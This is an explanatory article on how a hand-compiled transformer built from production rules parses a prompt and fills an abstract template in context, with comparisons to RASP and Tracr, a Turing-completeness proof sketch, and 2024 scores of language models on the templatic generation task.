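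- After `V`, it should match the `V` in the example's answer and ignore those in the two questions, so the role must include the region. The next symbol there is `B`, the first of slot 1, and the cue's symbol with the same role is `F`.

A head that predicts the next role from earlier roles in this way is a symbolic induction head. Another head would have to turn the predicted role back into a symbol, because a model can't output a role such as "first symbol of slot 1".

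The circuit could stay much the same. If the attention score used an encoding of each token's role in place of the token's encoding $e(t_j)$, the head would match roles with roles and copy a role instead of a token. Olsson and colleagues similarly suggested that the abstract heads they found may be induction heads that behave more abstractly because they read more abstract representations built by earlier layers. For Swap, those layers would have to work out that `V` is a delimiter and that `L` is the end of slot 2, since a previous-token head records neither.

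## How can attention divide a prompt into delimiters and slots?

A head can match symbols by role only if earlier layers have already identified the roles. Smolensky and colleagues show one way attention can identify them. They wrote a symbolic program that parses a prompt and compiled it into a transformer's weights, so they know exactly what every weight is for.

The construction is meant to show how a network *could* do in-context learning with fairly standard, general-purpose mechanisms. It doesn't address how trained models actually do it, partly because there were few hypotheses precise enough to test. The hope is that the construction will supply some.

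The program has two parts. PARSE labels every symbol in the prompt with its role, and GEN uses the labels to write the answer.

### Named variables at each position

In this network, the residual stream at each position holds a set of named variables. The main ones are listed below, with their values at the `K` in Swap's cue, `Q F G V J K L A`, after PARSE finishes.

| Variable | What it records | Value for `K` |
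|---|---|---|
| symbol, $s$ | the token itself | `K` |
| position, $p$ | its place in the prompt | 18 |
| region, $r$ | example question (XQ), example answer (XA), cue question (CQ) or cue answer (CA) | CQ |
| field, $f$ | which slot or delimiter it belongs to | F2 |
| index, $d$ | 0 if it comes first in its field, 1 if not | 1 |
| type, $t$ | delimiter or slot | slot |

At the start, the network has only the symbols and their positions. PARSE has to fill in the rest.

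Each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, called a register, which is a block of neurons with one neuron for each possible value. The neuron for the current value is 1 and the others are 0. If a register had only the four region values, in the order XQ, XA, CQ, CA, then CQ would be $(0,0,1,0)$. The simulator that accompanies the preprint has 41 registers of 96 neurons each, so the state of one position is a list of 3,936 numbers. Many of the extra registers hold copies of the previous position's variables, or values for a query to compare with a key.

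This is a very simple tensor product representation, in which the variables are the roles. In the journal's appendices, Smolensky and colleagues show that the same computation also works when every value is spread over many neurons, provided that the role vectors are orthogonal and all the vectors have length one. This is important for finding such variables in a trained model, because training is unlikely to reserve one neuron for "region = CQ".

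A parse is normally a tree in which the prompt divides into regions, regions into fields, and fields into symbols. The network has no separate places for the nodes of a tree, so each symbol carries the labels of its region and field. `J`, `K` and `L` all have region CQ and field F2, and their neighbours have other fields, so they form one filler. The two `D E` strings, one in the example's question and one in its answer, also have field F2. The shared field label shows that all three strings fill the same slot, and their region labels distinguish them.

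Smolensky and colleagues take this way of encoding a tree from Geoffrey Hinton's GLOM model. It has difficulty with recursion because a register holds only one value. If a phrase contained another phrase of the same type, the inner symbols would need two values for one variable.

### How a rule becomes an attention layer

PARSE is a production system, which is a list of condition-action rules (productions) that read and write a shared store of symbols. Several leading theories of human cognition use production systems, often with powerful pattern matching, but Smolensky and colleagues allow much less. A condition can only test whether a variable equals or differs from another variable or a fixed value, and an action can only write values into variables. These limits keep each production simple enough for a single attention layer to implement.

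A production refers to two positions. $N$ is the position that it updates, and $n$ is the position that it reads from. The network applies the production to every $N$ in the prompt at once. A typical case is P6, which puts identical symbols in the same field:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Condition:} &\quad s[n] == s[N] \\
\text{Action:} &\quad f[N] := f[n]
\end{aligned}
$$

Before any labelling, each position's field is just its own position number, as a placeholder. In Swap, `B` occurs at positions 2 and 11, so four pairs of positions satisfy the condition for `B`:

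| Position updated, $N$ | Position read, $n$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | position 11 gets field 2, as intended |
| 11 | 11 | none |
| 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 11 | position 2 gets field 11, which is unwanted |

When several positions match, the network reads from the leftmost. For $N = 11$ that is position 2, so position 11 takes its label from position 2. For $N = 2$ the leftmost match is position 2 itself, so its label stays the same. Every position matches itself, so the leftmost match is never to the right of $N$, and information can move only from an earlier copy to a later one. If each `B` read from the other instead, they would swap labels, and the labels would still differ.

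The complete program has a stricter version of P6 that also requires $n$ to be in the example's question and $N$ to be in the example's answer with its type still unset. It then sets the type of $N$ to "slot". With these tests, reading from left to right no longer depends on the leftmost rule, because the question always comes before the answer.

To turn the production into a layer, the compiler gives each test a register in both the query and the key. For the test $s[n] == s[N]$, the query contains the symbol at $N$ and the key contains the symbol at $n$. If a test concerns only $n$, the query contains the required value as a constant, and if it concerns only $N$, the key does. The table shows the strict version of P6, comparing the query at position 11 with the keys from three positions. The last test uses a flag that is 1 during parsing.

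| Test | Query from 11 | Key from 2 | Key from 5 | Key from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same symbol | `B` | `B` | `D` | `B` |
| $n$ is in the example question | XQ | XQ | XQ | XA |
| $N$ is in the example answer | XA | XA | XA | XA |
| $N$ has no type yet | unset | unset | unset | unset |
| parsing is under way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Registers that match | | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Because each value is a single 1 among zeros, the dot product of a query and a key counts the matching registers. The layer divides this count by the number of registers set in the query and accepts a key only if the result is exactly 1. In this example, only the key at position 2 meets this condition.

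The value vector carries out the action. The vector from position 2 contains field 2 and the type "slot". The layer doubles this vector and adds it to the state at position 11. In that position's field register, the neuron for the old value, field 11, now has activation 1, and the neuron for the new value, field 2, has activation 2. A normalization step then sets the largest entry in each register to 1 and the rest to 0, so the new value replaces the old one. Registers that the value vector leaves blank do not change.

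To copy one variable into another, the compiler puts an identity matrix in the block of the weight matrix ($W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$) that connects their registers. It supplies constants through a bias vector, which the layer adds after multiplying by the matrix.

An ordinary attention head could approximate this, but only with scores further apart than 5 and 4. With those scores, the softmax would give position 2 only about 2.7 times as much weight as each near miss. Multiplying the scores by ten would raise the ratio to about 22,000, which is close to a single choice. Even then, a softmax would split its weight between equally good matches, whereas this network picks one. When nothing matches, this network leaves the state unchanged, but a softmax must still put its weight somewhere, as induction heads do at the start of the text.

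### Parsing Swap

The preprint's full listing of PARSE has 24 productions, each with its own layer. Six only copy variables from each position to the next, much as a previous-token head does. The other 18 do the parsing, shown below for the 20-symbol Swap prompt.

One production marks position 1 as the start of the example's question region. Another finds the same symbol, `Q`, at position 13 and marks it as the start of the cue. Each unlabelled position then takes the region label of its left neighbour. The `A` at position 7 starts the example's answer, which runs through position 12, and the `A` at position 20 starts the answer that GEN will write.

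`V` occurs in both questions, so the network marks positions 4 and 16 as delimiters. Position 16 takes its field label from position 4. The `V` in the example's answer, at position 10, is also marked as a delimiter and gets the same label.

**Links between question and answer.** P6 now gives the `D`, `E`, `B` and `C` in the example's answer the same labels as their copies in the question. Any symbol in the answer that still has no type must be a delimiter that the answer adds, like the equals sign in `jp = .`. Swap adds no such delimiters. All other symbols without a type must belong to slots.

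The cue's symbols `F G` and `J K L` are new, so nothing yet connects them to the example. Production P8 connects them through the delimiters. A slot symbol directly after a delimiter in the cue's question takes the field of the slot symbol directly after the same delimiter in the example's question. `F` follows `Q`, as `B` did, so it gets `B`'s field. `J` likewise gets `D`'s field because both follow `V`.

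Finally, each slot symbol that follows another slot symbol copies that symbol's field, so the whole filler has the same field. `K` copies its field from `J`, and then `L` copies from `K`. The index becomes 0 wherever the field changes.

The table gives the field labels just before P8 and at the end, along with the other variables.

| Position | Symbol | Region | Type | Field before P8 | Final field | Index |
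|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Q` | XQ | delimiter | FQ | FQ | 0 |
| 2 | `B` | XQ | slot | 2 | F1 | 0 |
| 3 | `C` | XQ | slot | 3 | F1 | 1 |
| 4 | `V` | XQ | delimiter | 4 | FV | 0 |
| 5 | `D` | XQ | slot | 5 | F2 | 0 |
| 6 | `E` | XQ | slot | 6 | F2 | 1 |
| 7 | `A` | XA | delimiter | FA | FA | 0 |
| 8 | `D` | XA | slot | 5 | F2 | 0 |
| 9 | `E` | XA | slot | 6 | F2 | 1 |
| 10 | `V` | XA | delimiter | 4 | FV | 0 |
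| 11 | `B` | XA | slot | 2 | F1 | 0 |
| 12 | `C` | XA | slot | 3 | F1 | 1 |
| 13 | `Q` | CQ | delimiter | FQ | FQ | 0 |
| 14 | `F` | CQ | slot | 14 | F1 | 0 |
| 15 | `G` | CQ | slot | 15 | F1 | 1 |
| 16 | `V` | CQ | delimiter | 4 | FV | 0 |
| 17 | `J` | CQ | slot | 17 | F2 | 0 |
| 18 | `K` | CQ | slot | 18 | F2 | 1 |
| 19 | `L` | CQ | slot | 19 | F2 | 1 |
| 20 | `A` | CA | delimiter | FA | FA | 0 |

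F1, FV and F2 are readable names for the program's labels 2, 4 and 5, which are the positions where these fields begin in the example's question. The final fields in the example's answer are FA, F2, FV and F1, in that order. This sequence is the answer's half of the template, and it contains none of the example's fillers.

P8 has the most complicated condition in the program, with eight tests besides the parsing flag. Smolensky and colleagues consider it the core production for copying a whole constituent. P8 identifies a filler by the delimiter before it, regardless of length, so the three-symbol `J K L` ends up in the same slot as the two-symbol `D E`.

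The parse is exact for prompts that obey the task's rules, but it can fail on prompts that break them. In particular, this parser needs the ban on shared symbols. Suppose the cue's first filler were `F B` instead of `F G`. A person would probably dismiss the repeated `B` as a coincidence, but PARSE would mark both `B`s in the questions as delimiters. Then no slot symbol would come directly after `Q` in the example's question, so P8 would find no field for `F`.

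### The step that looks ahead

At position 4, the network has to mark `V` as a delimiter because `V` occurs again at position 16. This is production P5a:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Condition:} &\quad r[n] == \text{CQ},\quad r[N] == \text{XQ},\quad s[n] == s[N] \\
\text{Action:} &\quad t[N] := \text{delimiter}
\end{aligned}
$$

The position that it reads from comes after the one that it updates. Most language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A decoder therefore can't carry out P5a, and adding layers wouldn't help. Two prompts with the same example show why:

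- `Q B C V D A B C Q F G V H A` should continue with `F G`. The repeated `V` is the delimiter, and the answer copies the first slot, which held `B C`.
- `Q B C V D A B C Q F C G H A` should continue with `F C`. Here `C` is the delimiter, and the answer is the first slot, which held only `B`, followed by `C`.

The `C` at position 3 is part of a filler in one prompt and a delimiter in the other. The two prompts are identical up to position 10, and a decoder's state at position 3 depends only on the first three symbols. That state is therefore the same for both prompts in every layer, so it can't contain the right type for both. The template can't be determined from the example until the cue arrives.

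Smolensky and colleagues describe P5a as the only production that needs to look forward, but in their full listing, the production that labels the `V` in the example's answer also looks forward, with position 10 reading from position 16. Position 10 could easily read from position 4 instead, because position 4 already has the right label by then.

Replacing P5a would take more work, because a decoder would have to record the conclusion later in the prompt. Position 16 can attend back to the `V` at position 4 and mark itself as a delimiter, and every later position can use that mark. The final `A` can attend to the whole prompt. So a decoder could presumably parse the prompt too, but it would have to finish parsing the example in the cue or while writing the answer. If trained decoders do fill templates, a researcher should expect any delimiter label at position 4 to be only a guess.

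The guess could be a good one, because delimiters in the dataset that accompanies the paper are punctuation marks and other special characters, while fillers are nearly always made of two-letter strings or English words. A model trained on that dataset could learn to recognize a delimiter the first time it appears. A second worked example would also help a decoder, because `V` would already have recurred before the cue began.

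PARSE also differs from ordinary transformers in that it spreads region labels by running the same two layers repeatedly until nothing changes. In Swap, the first label moves one position per pass, so it takes 11 passes to get from position 1 to position 12. Longer prompts need more passes, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. The loop may not be essential. The programming language also lets a production choose the rightmost match among earlier positions, so each symbol could probably find the nearest region marker in a single step.

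### RASP and Tracr

Other researchers had compiled programs into transformers before Smolensky and colleagues did. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which compiles many RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it partly so that researchers could test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanisms are known. The journal appendices compare RASP and Tracr with the production-system language that Smolensky and colleagues call PSL.

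RASP works on whole sequences. Its "select" operation compares two sequences position by position to produce an attention pattern, and its "aggregate" operation averages the values that pattern selects. Feed-forward blocks do arithmetic on each position separately. For example, to reverse `abcde`, a RASP program must first find the string's length. Every position averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.2, and a feed-forward block takes the reciprocal, 5. For each position $i$, numbered from 0, the block then computes the opposite position, $5 - i - 1$, and a second attention layer copies the letter from there, so position 0 gets `e` from position 4.

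PSL has no averaging and no feed-forward blocks. PARSE and GEN don't need them, since filling a template only requires copying symbols. But PSL can test several variables in one attention step, while a basic RASP selector compares just one pair of sequences. Programmers can combine selectors in RASP, but Tracr can't compile the combinations, although Lindner and colleagues discuss how it might be done. The eight tests of P8 would therefore be awkward to express in a form Tracr can compile. A programmer might instead use feed-forward blocks to merge several variables into one before comparing them, but this would require extra layers and a much larger set of values.

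The two approaches also use the residual stream differently. Tracr gives every intermediate result its own subspace, so the stream records the program's steps. PSL keeps a fixed set of variables that describe each symbol and overwrites them as the parse improves. For instance, the field of `L` in Swap starts as 19 and ends as 5. The fixed variables make a PSL state easier to read as a parse, and a researcher could look for them in any model that does the task, whatever steps it takes. RASP programs have no loops over layers, which brings them closer to ordinary transformers. But they can look ahead too, as when position 0 reads from position 4 in the reversal example.

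## How can a transformer write the new answer from the template?

Once PARSE has labelled the Swap prompt, GEN, the other half of the program, can write the answer. Smolensky and colleagues designed GEN to take the order of the fields from the example's answer and the symbols from the cue's question.

GEN writes one symbol at a time. ContField continues a filler that has already begun, and NextField selects the next field and writes its first symbol.

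The network writes each symbol of the answer by overwriting an existing symbol. Position 20 starts with the prompt's final `A`. GEN replaces that symbol with `J` and updates the field, region and index to match. The network then copies the entire state of position 20 to position 21, changing only the position number, and runs its layers again to turn the `J` at position 21 into a `K`. In the productions below, $N$ is the position of the latest symbol and $n$ is the position that the network reads from.

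The flag that is 1 during parsing separates PARSE from GEN. The last production in PARSE sets the flag to 0 only at position 20, and every production in GEN requires a 0 at $N$. The rest of the prompt therefore keeps its labels, and each new position inherits the 0 from the position before it.

### ContField and NextField

ContField is a single production:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Condition:} &\quad s[n-1] == s[N],\quad r[n-1] == \text{CQ},\quad d[n] == 1 \\
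\text{Action:} &\quad s[N] := s[n],\quad f[N] := f[n],\quad r[N] := \text{CA},\quad d[N] := 1
\end{aligned}
$$

ContField finds the current symbol in the cue's question and copies the symbol after it. (As in PARSE, a bookkeeping layer first copies each position's variables to the next position.) ContField works like an induction head, except that the match must be in the cue's question and the copied symbol must not be the first in its field. After `L`, a literal induction head copies the `A` that came next in the prompt. ContField can't, because that `A` begins a new field and has index 0, so it stops at the end of every filler, whatever its length.

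NextField then takes over, in two steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textbf{NextField1}\quad \text{Condition:} &\quad f[n-1] == f[N],\quad r[n-1] == \text{XA},\quad d[n] == 0 \\
\text{Action:} &\quad f'[N] := f[n] \\[4pt]
\textbf{NextField2}\quad \text{Condition:} &\quad f[n] == f'[N],\quad r[n] == \text{CQ},\quad d[n] == 0 \\
\text{Action:} &\quad s[N] := s[n],\quad f[N] := f[n],\quad r[N] := \text{CA},\quad d[N] := 0
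\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the network has just written `L`, which belongs to F2. NextField1 finds where F2 ends and another field begins in the example's answer. This is position 10, where the field is FV, so NextField1 records FV in a temporary variable, $f'$. NextField2 then finds the start of FV in the cue's question, at position 16, and copies the `V`.

NextField1 is also a form of induction, but it matches fields instead of symbols. It acts as a symbolic induction head, and NextField2 acts as a retrieval head, which turns a predicted role back into a symbol. NextField1 can predict the next field from the latest field alone because no field occurs twice in an answer.

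The full trace for Swap is:

| Position $N$ | Latest symbol | Rule | Next field found at | Symbol read from | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | `A` | NextField | 8 (F2) | 17 | `J` |
| 21 | `J` | ContField | | 18 | `K` |
| 22 | `K` | ContField | | 19 | `L` |
| 23 | `L` | NextField | 10 (FV) | 16 | `V` |
| 24 | `V` | NextField | 11 (F1) | 14 | `F` |
| 25 | `F` | ContField | | 15 | `G` |

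ContField writes `K`, `L` and `G`, which a literal induction head would also predict correctly. NextField writes the three symbols that the induction head gets wrong.

Nothing in this prompt marks the end of an answer. After `G`, these rules would write a `Q` next, because the example's answer ends with slot 1 and the cue's `Q` comes right after it. Smolensky and colleagues leave the stopping condition open but suggest a special end symbol. In their test prompts, every example answer ends with a full stop, which the network copies into the new answer.

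### Branching, and words that only answers contain

The network applies every production in turn, so something has to stop NextField from acting after ContField has written a symbol. Otherwise, NextField would replace the `K` with a `V`, and the answer would be `J V F`.

Smolensky and colleagues prevent this with a branch variable named `end`. It starts at 0 for each new symbol, and ContField sets it to 1 if there is something to copy. The NextField productions run only if `end` is still 0. This gives the network an if-then-else choice without a central controller, because a query and key can match `end` like any other register.

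NextField2 also can't produce fixed words that appear in answers but not in questions, because it fetches every symbol from the cue's question. For example, one of the test prompts turns an active sentence into a passive one. Its example is `Q x V y A y Was V By x .` and its cue is `Q u V w A`. The correct answer is `w Was V By u .`, but `Was`, `By` and the full stop don't appear in the cue.

Another production, NextField3, handles these symbols. It works like NextField2 but reads from the example's answer. In the passive prompt, NextField2 supplies `w`, `V` and `u`, and NextField3 supplies the other three symbols. A fixed phrase of several words needs no extra rule, because the parser gives each word its own field.

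NextField3 must not run when NextField2 has succeeded. In Swap, it would otherwise find the start of F2 in the example's answer and replace the new `J` with the old `D`, which is the literal induction head's first mistake. A second branch variable, `x_temp`, prevents this. NextField2 sets it to 1, and NextField3 runs only when it is 0. Because each position inherits the whole state of the previous position, GEN begins by resetting both branch variables.

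GEN has seven productions, including three for bookkeeping. None of them requires looking ahead in the prompt or running in a loop, so the harder departures from an ordinary decoder are all in PARSE.

### The tests

Smolensky and colleagues tried the network on nine hand-written prompts, and it answered all of them correctly. One was a version of Swap. Another had the example `Q john loves mary A mary hugs john .`, so the correct answer to "sue loves bill" was "bill hugs sue". Others rearranged logical and algebraic formulas, for example by turning "x => y" into "y or not x".

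They then ran it on the first 1,000 items from each of four parts of their dataset, and it got every item right:

| Part of the dataset | What its prompts contain |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 1, 2 or 4 slots, with fillers of 1, 2 or 4 two-letter strings |
| New symbols | upper-case strings in place of the usual lower-case ones |
| Longer fillers | 7 symbols in every filler |
| More slots | 7 slots in every template |

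The names of the last three parts describe how they differ from the training data, and networks trained on that data made many errors on them. But the hand-built network wasn't trained, so no symbol or length is out of distribution for it, and its productions only test whether symbols are equal. A correct program should get a perfect score, since the prompts came from a generator that follows the task's grammar. The 4,000 correct answers are good evidence that the program and the compilers have no serious bugs, but they don't measure generalization in the sense that applies to a trained model.

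*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, a conference abstract by Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, describes the network as fully explainable and perfect at its task. Both descriptions are fair, but the task is the formal one, and most English prompts break its rules.

### What the existence proof supports

The table lists the main differences between the network and a standard transformer, and whether a standard transformer could do this task without each of them.

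| Hand-built network | Standard transformer | Is the difference essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention selects one exact match or nothing | Attention spreads its weight over all available positions | Probably not, since large scores come close to a single choice |
| There are no MLPs, and each layer has one head | Most layers have an MLP and many heads | No, since the extra parts could output zero |
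| Some blocks of layers repeat until nothing changes | The number of layers is fixed | Probably not |
| The whole final state passes to the next position | Only the chosen token passes to the next position | No, if the network looks up the field again |

In the last row, NextField1 needs the field of the latest symbol, which is F2. A standard model passes on only the token `L`, without its field. But under the task's rules, every copy of a symbol has the same field, so one more attention layer could find `L` in the cue's question and copy its label. State passing is therefore convenient here but not necessary. Developers usually train a language model on all positions of a text at once by giving it the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that this parallel training becomes difficult or impossible if each position also needs the final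 state of the position before it.

Other researchers have built and trained networks with some of these features. Smolensky and colleagues point out in the journal appendices that the feedback transformer and the staircase transformer pass processed states forward, and that the universal transformer repeats its layers. They also suggest adding exact matching to ordinary transformers as a soft bias during training, and cite Csordás and colleagues (2021), who found that a similar constraint on attention helped networks handle more deeply nested inputs.

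In those appendices, Smolensky and colleagues call the compiled network an "existence proof". It does prove that attention, with these changes, can infer a template from one example and fill it with new material. The same seems very plausible for a standard transformer, but the proof doesn't quite cover that case. To extend it, someone would have to replace the loops and the state passing and rearrange the part of PARSE that looks ahead. Smolensky and colleagues claim only to come close to explaining how in-context learning is possible for "a modestly modified type of transformer".

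The construction also makes specific predictions about trained models. Suppose a trained model has just written `L` in Swap. If it uses something like NextField, one of its heads should attend to the `V` in the example's answer, at position 10, even though `L` has never come before a `V` in this prompt. A literal induction head would attend to the `A` at position 20 instead. Smolensky and colleagues propose comparisons like this for every production, to screen a model's heads for ones that might implement it.

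A candidate head would then need a causal test. One suggested test uses DISCOVER, a technique that approximates a hidden vector as a sum of roles bound to fillers. If the fit is good, a researcher can subtract one filler's contribution, add another's and see whether the output changes accordingly. Soulos and colleagues did this in 2020 with a network that translated commands into actions. When they replaced the contribution of "twice" with that of "thrice" in the network's encoding of "jump twice after run left", it produced the actions for "jump thrice after run left".

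A trained model probably doesn't have the program laid out layer by layer, though. The hand-built network has one production per layer, for a total of 31 layers in the preprint's full listing (the discussion section gives 29 productions). Trained transformers do the task with far fewer layers. Several productions could share a layer as separate heads if their actions don't conflict, and a trained model's vectors presumably encode much else.

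### Turing completeness

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that PSL, the language of their productions, is Turing complete, which means that PSL programs can compute anything that any computer program can, given unlimited time and memory. They do this by simulating a Turing machine, which has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square at a time, and an internal state. Each of the machine's instructions has the form

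$$\sigma_0,\, S_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_1,\, S_1,\, \delta .$$

If the machine is in state $\sigma_0$ and reads the symbol $S_0$, it writes $S_1$, changes to state $\sigma_1$ and moves its head one square in the direction $\delta$, left or right.

In the simulation, each position in the network is one square of the tape. It has three variables: the symbol on that square, a copy of the machine's state, and a head marker. The marker is 1 where the head is and 0 everywhere else, except during a move, when it briefly becomes L or R. Five productions carry out one instruction:

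1. If the marker is 1 and the state and symbol are $\sigma_0$ and $S_0$, write $\sigma_1$ and $S_1$ and set the marker to $\delta$.
2. If the square to the right has the marker L, set this square's marker to 1 and copy the new state.
3. If the square to the left has the marker R, do the same.
4. Change any marker that is L or R to 0.
5. Copy the state from the square with marker 1 to every other square.

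For example, suppose the tape contains `C B D`, the head is on the `B`, and the instruction is $\sigma_0, B \Rightarrow \sigma_1, X, R$. The table gives each square's symbol, marker and state.

| After production | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `C`, 0, $\sigma_0$ | `B`, 1, $\sigma_0$ | `D`, 0, $\sigma_0$ |
| 1 | `C`, 0, $\sigma_0$ | `X`, R, $\sigma_1$ | `D`, 0, $\sigma_0$ |
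| 2 | no change | no change | no change |
| 3 | `C`, 0, $\sigma_0$ | `X`, R, $\sigma_1$ | `D`, 1, $\sigma_1$ |
| 4 | `C`, 0, $\sigma_0$ | `X`, 0, $\sigma_1$ | `D`, 1, $\sigma_1$ |
| 5 | `C`, 0, $\sigma_1$ | `X`, 0, $\sigma_1$ | `D`, 1, $\sigma_1$ |

According to one of two theorems, a network of this type can simulate any given Turing machine. The network uses five layers per instruction, all in one block that repeats until no production applies. The machine's program is part of the network's weights.

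According to the other theorem, a single repeating block of five layers can simulate every Turing machine, because the program can go in the prompt. Each instruction occupies one position, which has separate variables for the old state, old symbol, new state, new symbol and direction. Production 1 now uses the current state and symbol as a query to find the matching instruction, then reads the new state, new symbol and direction from that position. This resembles in-context learning, since the weights stay the same and the prompt determines the task. But the user has to set those extra variables directly rather than write the instructions as ordinary text.

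Both simulations rely on the features a standard decoder lacks. The block must repeat as many times as the computation requires, production 2 reads from a later position, and the network keeps rewriting positions anywhere on the tape. An actual network also has a fixed number of positions, and its position register has one neuron for each, so a longer tape needs a larger network even though the PSL program stays the same.

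Earlier work had shown that transformers can be universal. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers with all-or-nothing attention are Turing complete. In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues got a pretrained language model to simulate a universal Turing machine by giving it 2,027 production rules to follow.

Smolensky and colleagues take their theorems as encouragement to look for productions in models trained on other tasks. The theorems remove the objection that PSL might be too limited to describe what such a model does, but they are not evidence that any trained model works this way. PSL is universal, so it can express a program that fills templates, but also one that always repeats the example's answer or one that picks a stored task from a list. Since PSL is compatible with every computable behaviour, observing a particular behaviour is not evidence for PSL. Even a PSL program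 that matched all of a model's answers might reach them by different steps.

In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, Smolensky and colleagues wrote that because PSL is universal, their work can inform the understanding of in-context learning in general. In the journal abstract, they describe PSL as highly general but no longer draw that inference, which seems to be the right correction.

### Repetition and nested functions

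In practice, the network is much more limited than one might expect from the theorems. A prompt must obey the task's ban on repeated symbols and slots, and it can demonstrate only one template. The ban made one hand-written test rather awkward. Smolensky and colleagues had to use different symbols for each pair of brackets and each division sign to state the rule for dividing one fraction by another.

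The productions show why the rules matter. Suppose the cue's filler is `J K J L`. ContField finds its place by looking for the latest symbol, and it always reads from the leftmost match. After the second `J`, it therefore goes back to the first and writes `K` again, so the answer becomes `J K J K J K` and never reaches the `L`.

Repeated slots cause the same trouble for NextField. If the example is `Q x A x + x .` and the cue is `Q a A`, the network writes `a + a` and must then predict what follows slot 1. In the example's answer, a plus sign follows it the first time and a full stop the second. NextField1 uses the leftmost match, so the network keeps writing `a + a + a` without end. With "Twice x" and the answer "x x", the parser treats the two adjacent copies as a single filler, so the network answers `a` instead of `a a`. To get these cases right, the program would need a variable that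 tracks its position in the answer as well as which field it is in.

Combining templates is a larger step. The preprint describes early work on a task called Nested Function Evaluation, in which the prompt defines several functions and then asks for an expression that contains one inside another. Given the definitions `swap (x, y) → y x` and `twice (x) → x x`, the network has to evaluate

`swap (twice (a b), swap (c, d))`

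Smolensky and colleagues propose a program that alternates between two behaviours. In *copy*, which is similar to ContField, the network repeats symbols from the prompt until it reaches a part that it can evaluate with a single definition. In *eval*, it evaluates that part and writes the result. Here the inner expressions give `a b a b` and `d c`, which leaves `swap (a b a b, d c)`, and evaluating that gives `d c a b a b`.

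The network writes its intermediate results into the continuation, which probably helps the registers handle recursion. If it replaces the inner expression with its result before processing the outer one, no symbol needs two field labels at once. The task would still require relaxing the present rules, because `swap` appears twice in the expression and `twice` uses its slot twice.

If the extension works, it would cover recursion and combining several templates. These are the two properties of symbolic computation on the preprint's list that Swap does not cover. Smolensky and colleagues described these results as preliminary in 2024, and the abstracts of their 2025 journal article and conference paper mention no results on nested functions.

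## How well do language models complete unfamiliar templates?

The hand-built network completes templates perfectly because its designers wrote the procedure into its weights, whereas trained language models must rely on what they learned from text. In September and October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues tested how well twelve of these models complete templates by giving each one 100 prompts from the dataset for the Templatic Generation Task.

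### The 2024 scores

The prompts came from the dataset's standard test. Each had one worked example and one, two or four slots, and each filler consisted of one, two or four lower-case strings. The prompts began with an instruction to complete the abstract pattern exactly once, pay close attention to special characters, and output only the final answer. The instruction did not include the task's rules, such as the ban on repeated symbols.

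The dataset has one correct continuation for each prompt, and the scores appear to be the share of prompts for which a model produced exactly that continuation. If so, a missing full stop counts as much as a scrambled template. The table gives the 2024 preprint's scores, with 95% confidence intervals based on the 100 prompts.

| Model | Correct (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75 | 66–82 |
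| Llama 3.1 405B | 60 | 50–69 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 47–66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48 | 38–58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 38–58 |
| o1-mini | 45 | 36–55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 29–48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23 | 16–32 |
| o1-preview | 18 | 12–27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 7–20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 7–20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 2–11 |

Two scores near 50% must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-4's lead is therefore probably real, but the order of the next four models is weak evidence of which are better.

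Size clearly mattered within the Llama family, but newer models did not seem to do better. GPT-4o scored below GPT-4. The o1 models reason in hidden text before they answer, yet o1-preview scored 18%, below the smaller o1-mini. That score is strange enough to suggest a formatting problem. Every example answer in the dataset ends with a full stop, so a model that habitually left it out would score zero under exact matching. This is a guess, because the preprint gives only totals for these models.

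All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since released far stronger ones, which would very probably score higher on this task. The 2024 results are still useful because they show the pattern of GPT-4's errors.

### Where GPT-4 went wrong

Smolensky and colleagues ran GPT-4 on variants of the task, again with 100 prompts each. The baseline is the score of 75% on the ordinary version.

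| Variant | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 slot, one-symbol filler | 96 |
| 2 slots, one-symbol fillers | 97 |
| 3, 5, 7 or 10 slots | 62, 35, 26, 23 |
| Fillers of 3, 5, 7 or 10 symbols | 100, 98, 96, 89 |
| 3, 4, 5, 7 or 10 examples | 86, 96, 95, 93, 92 |
| English words as filler symbols | 88 |
| Task grammar added to the instruction | 80 |
| Upper-case nonsense as filler symbols | 54 |

**Slots.** The number of slots had the largest effect. The fall from three slots to ten is roughly what one would expect if GPT-4 got each slot right five times in six, independently of the others. Its accuracy with $m$ slots would then be

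$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^m,$$

which gives 58%, 40%, 28% and 16% for three, five, seven and ten slots. The measured scores are all within sampling error of these figures. (Some answers skip slots, so the true rate per slot may be somewhat lower.) A score of 23% on ten slots therefore doesn't have to mean that GPT-4 had lost the template. A moderate error rate on each slot would be enough.

The same rate would give only 69% for two slots, but GPT-4 got 97%. The two-slot prompts had one-symbol fillers, while the prompts with three or more slots mixed fillers of one, two and four symbols. Part of the drop from 97% to 62% may therefore come from having to find where each filler ends, rather than from the added slots.

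**Filler length.** GPT-4 apparently coped well with long fillers, but these scores are hard to reconcile with the baseline. It got 100% on the prompts with three-symbol fillers and 75% on the baseline prompts, even though the preprint lists both sets as having one, two or four slots, and the baseline fillers were one to four symbols long. If GPT-4's true accuracy on the three-symbol prompts had been 75%, the probability of getting all 100 right would be about 3 in 10 trillion.

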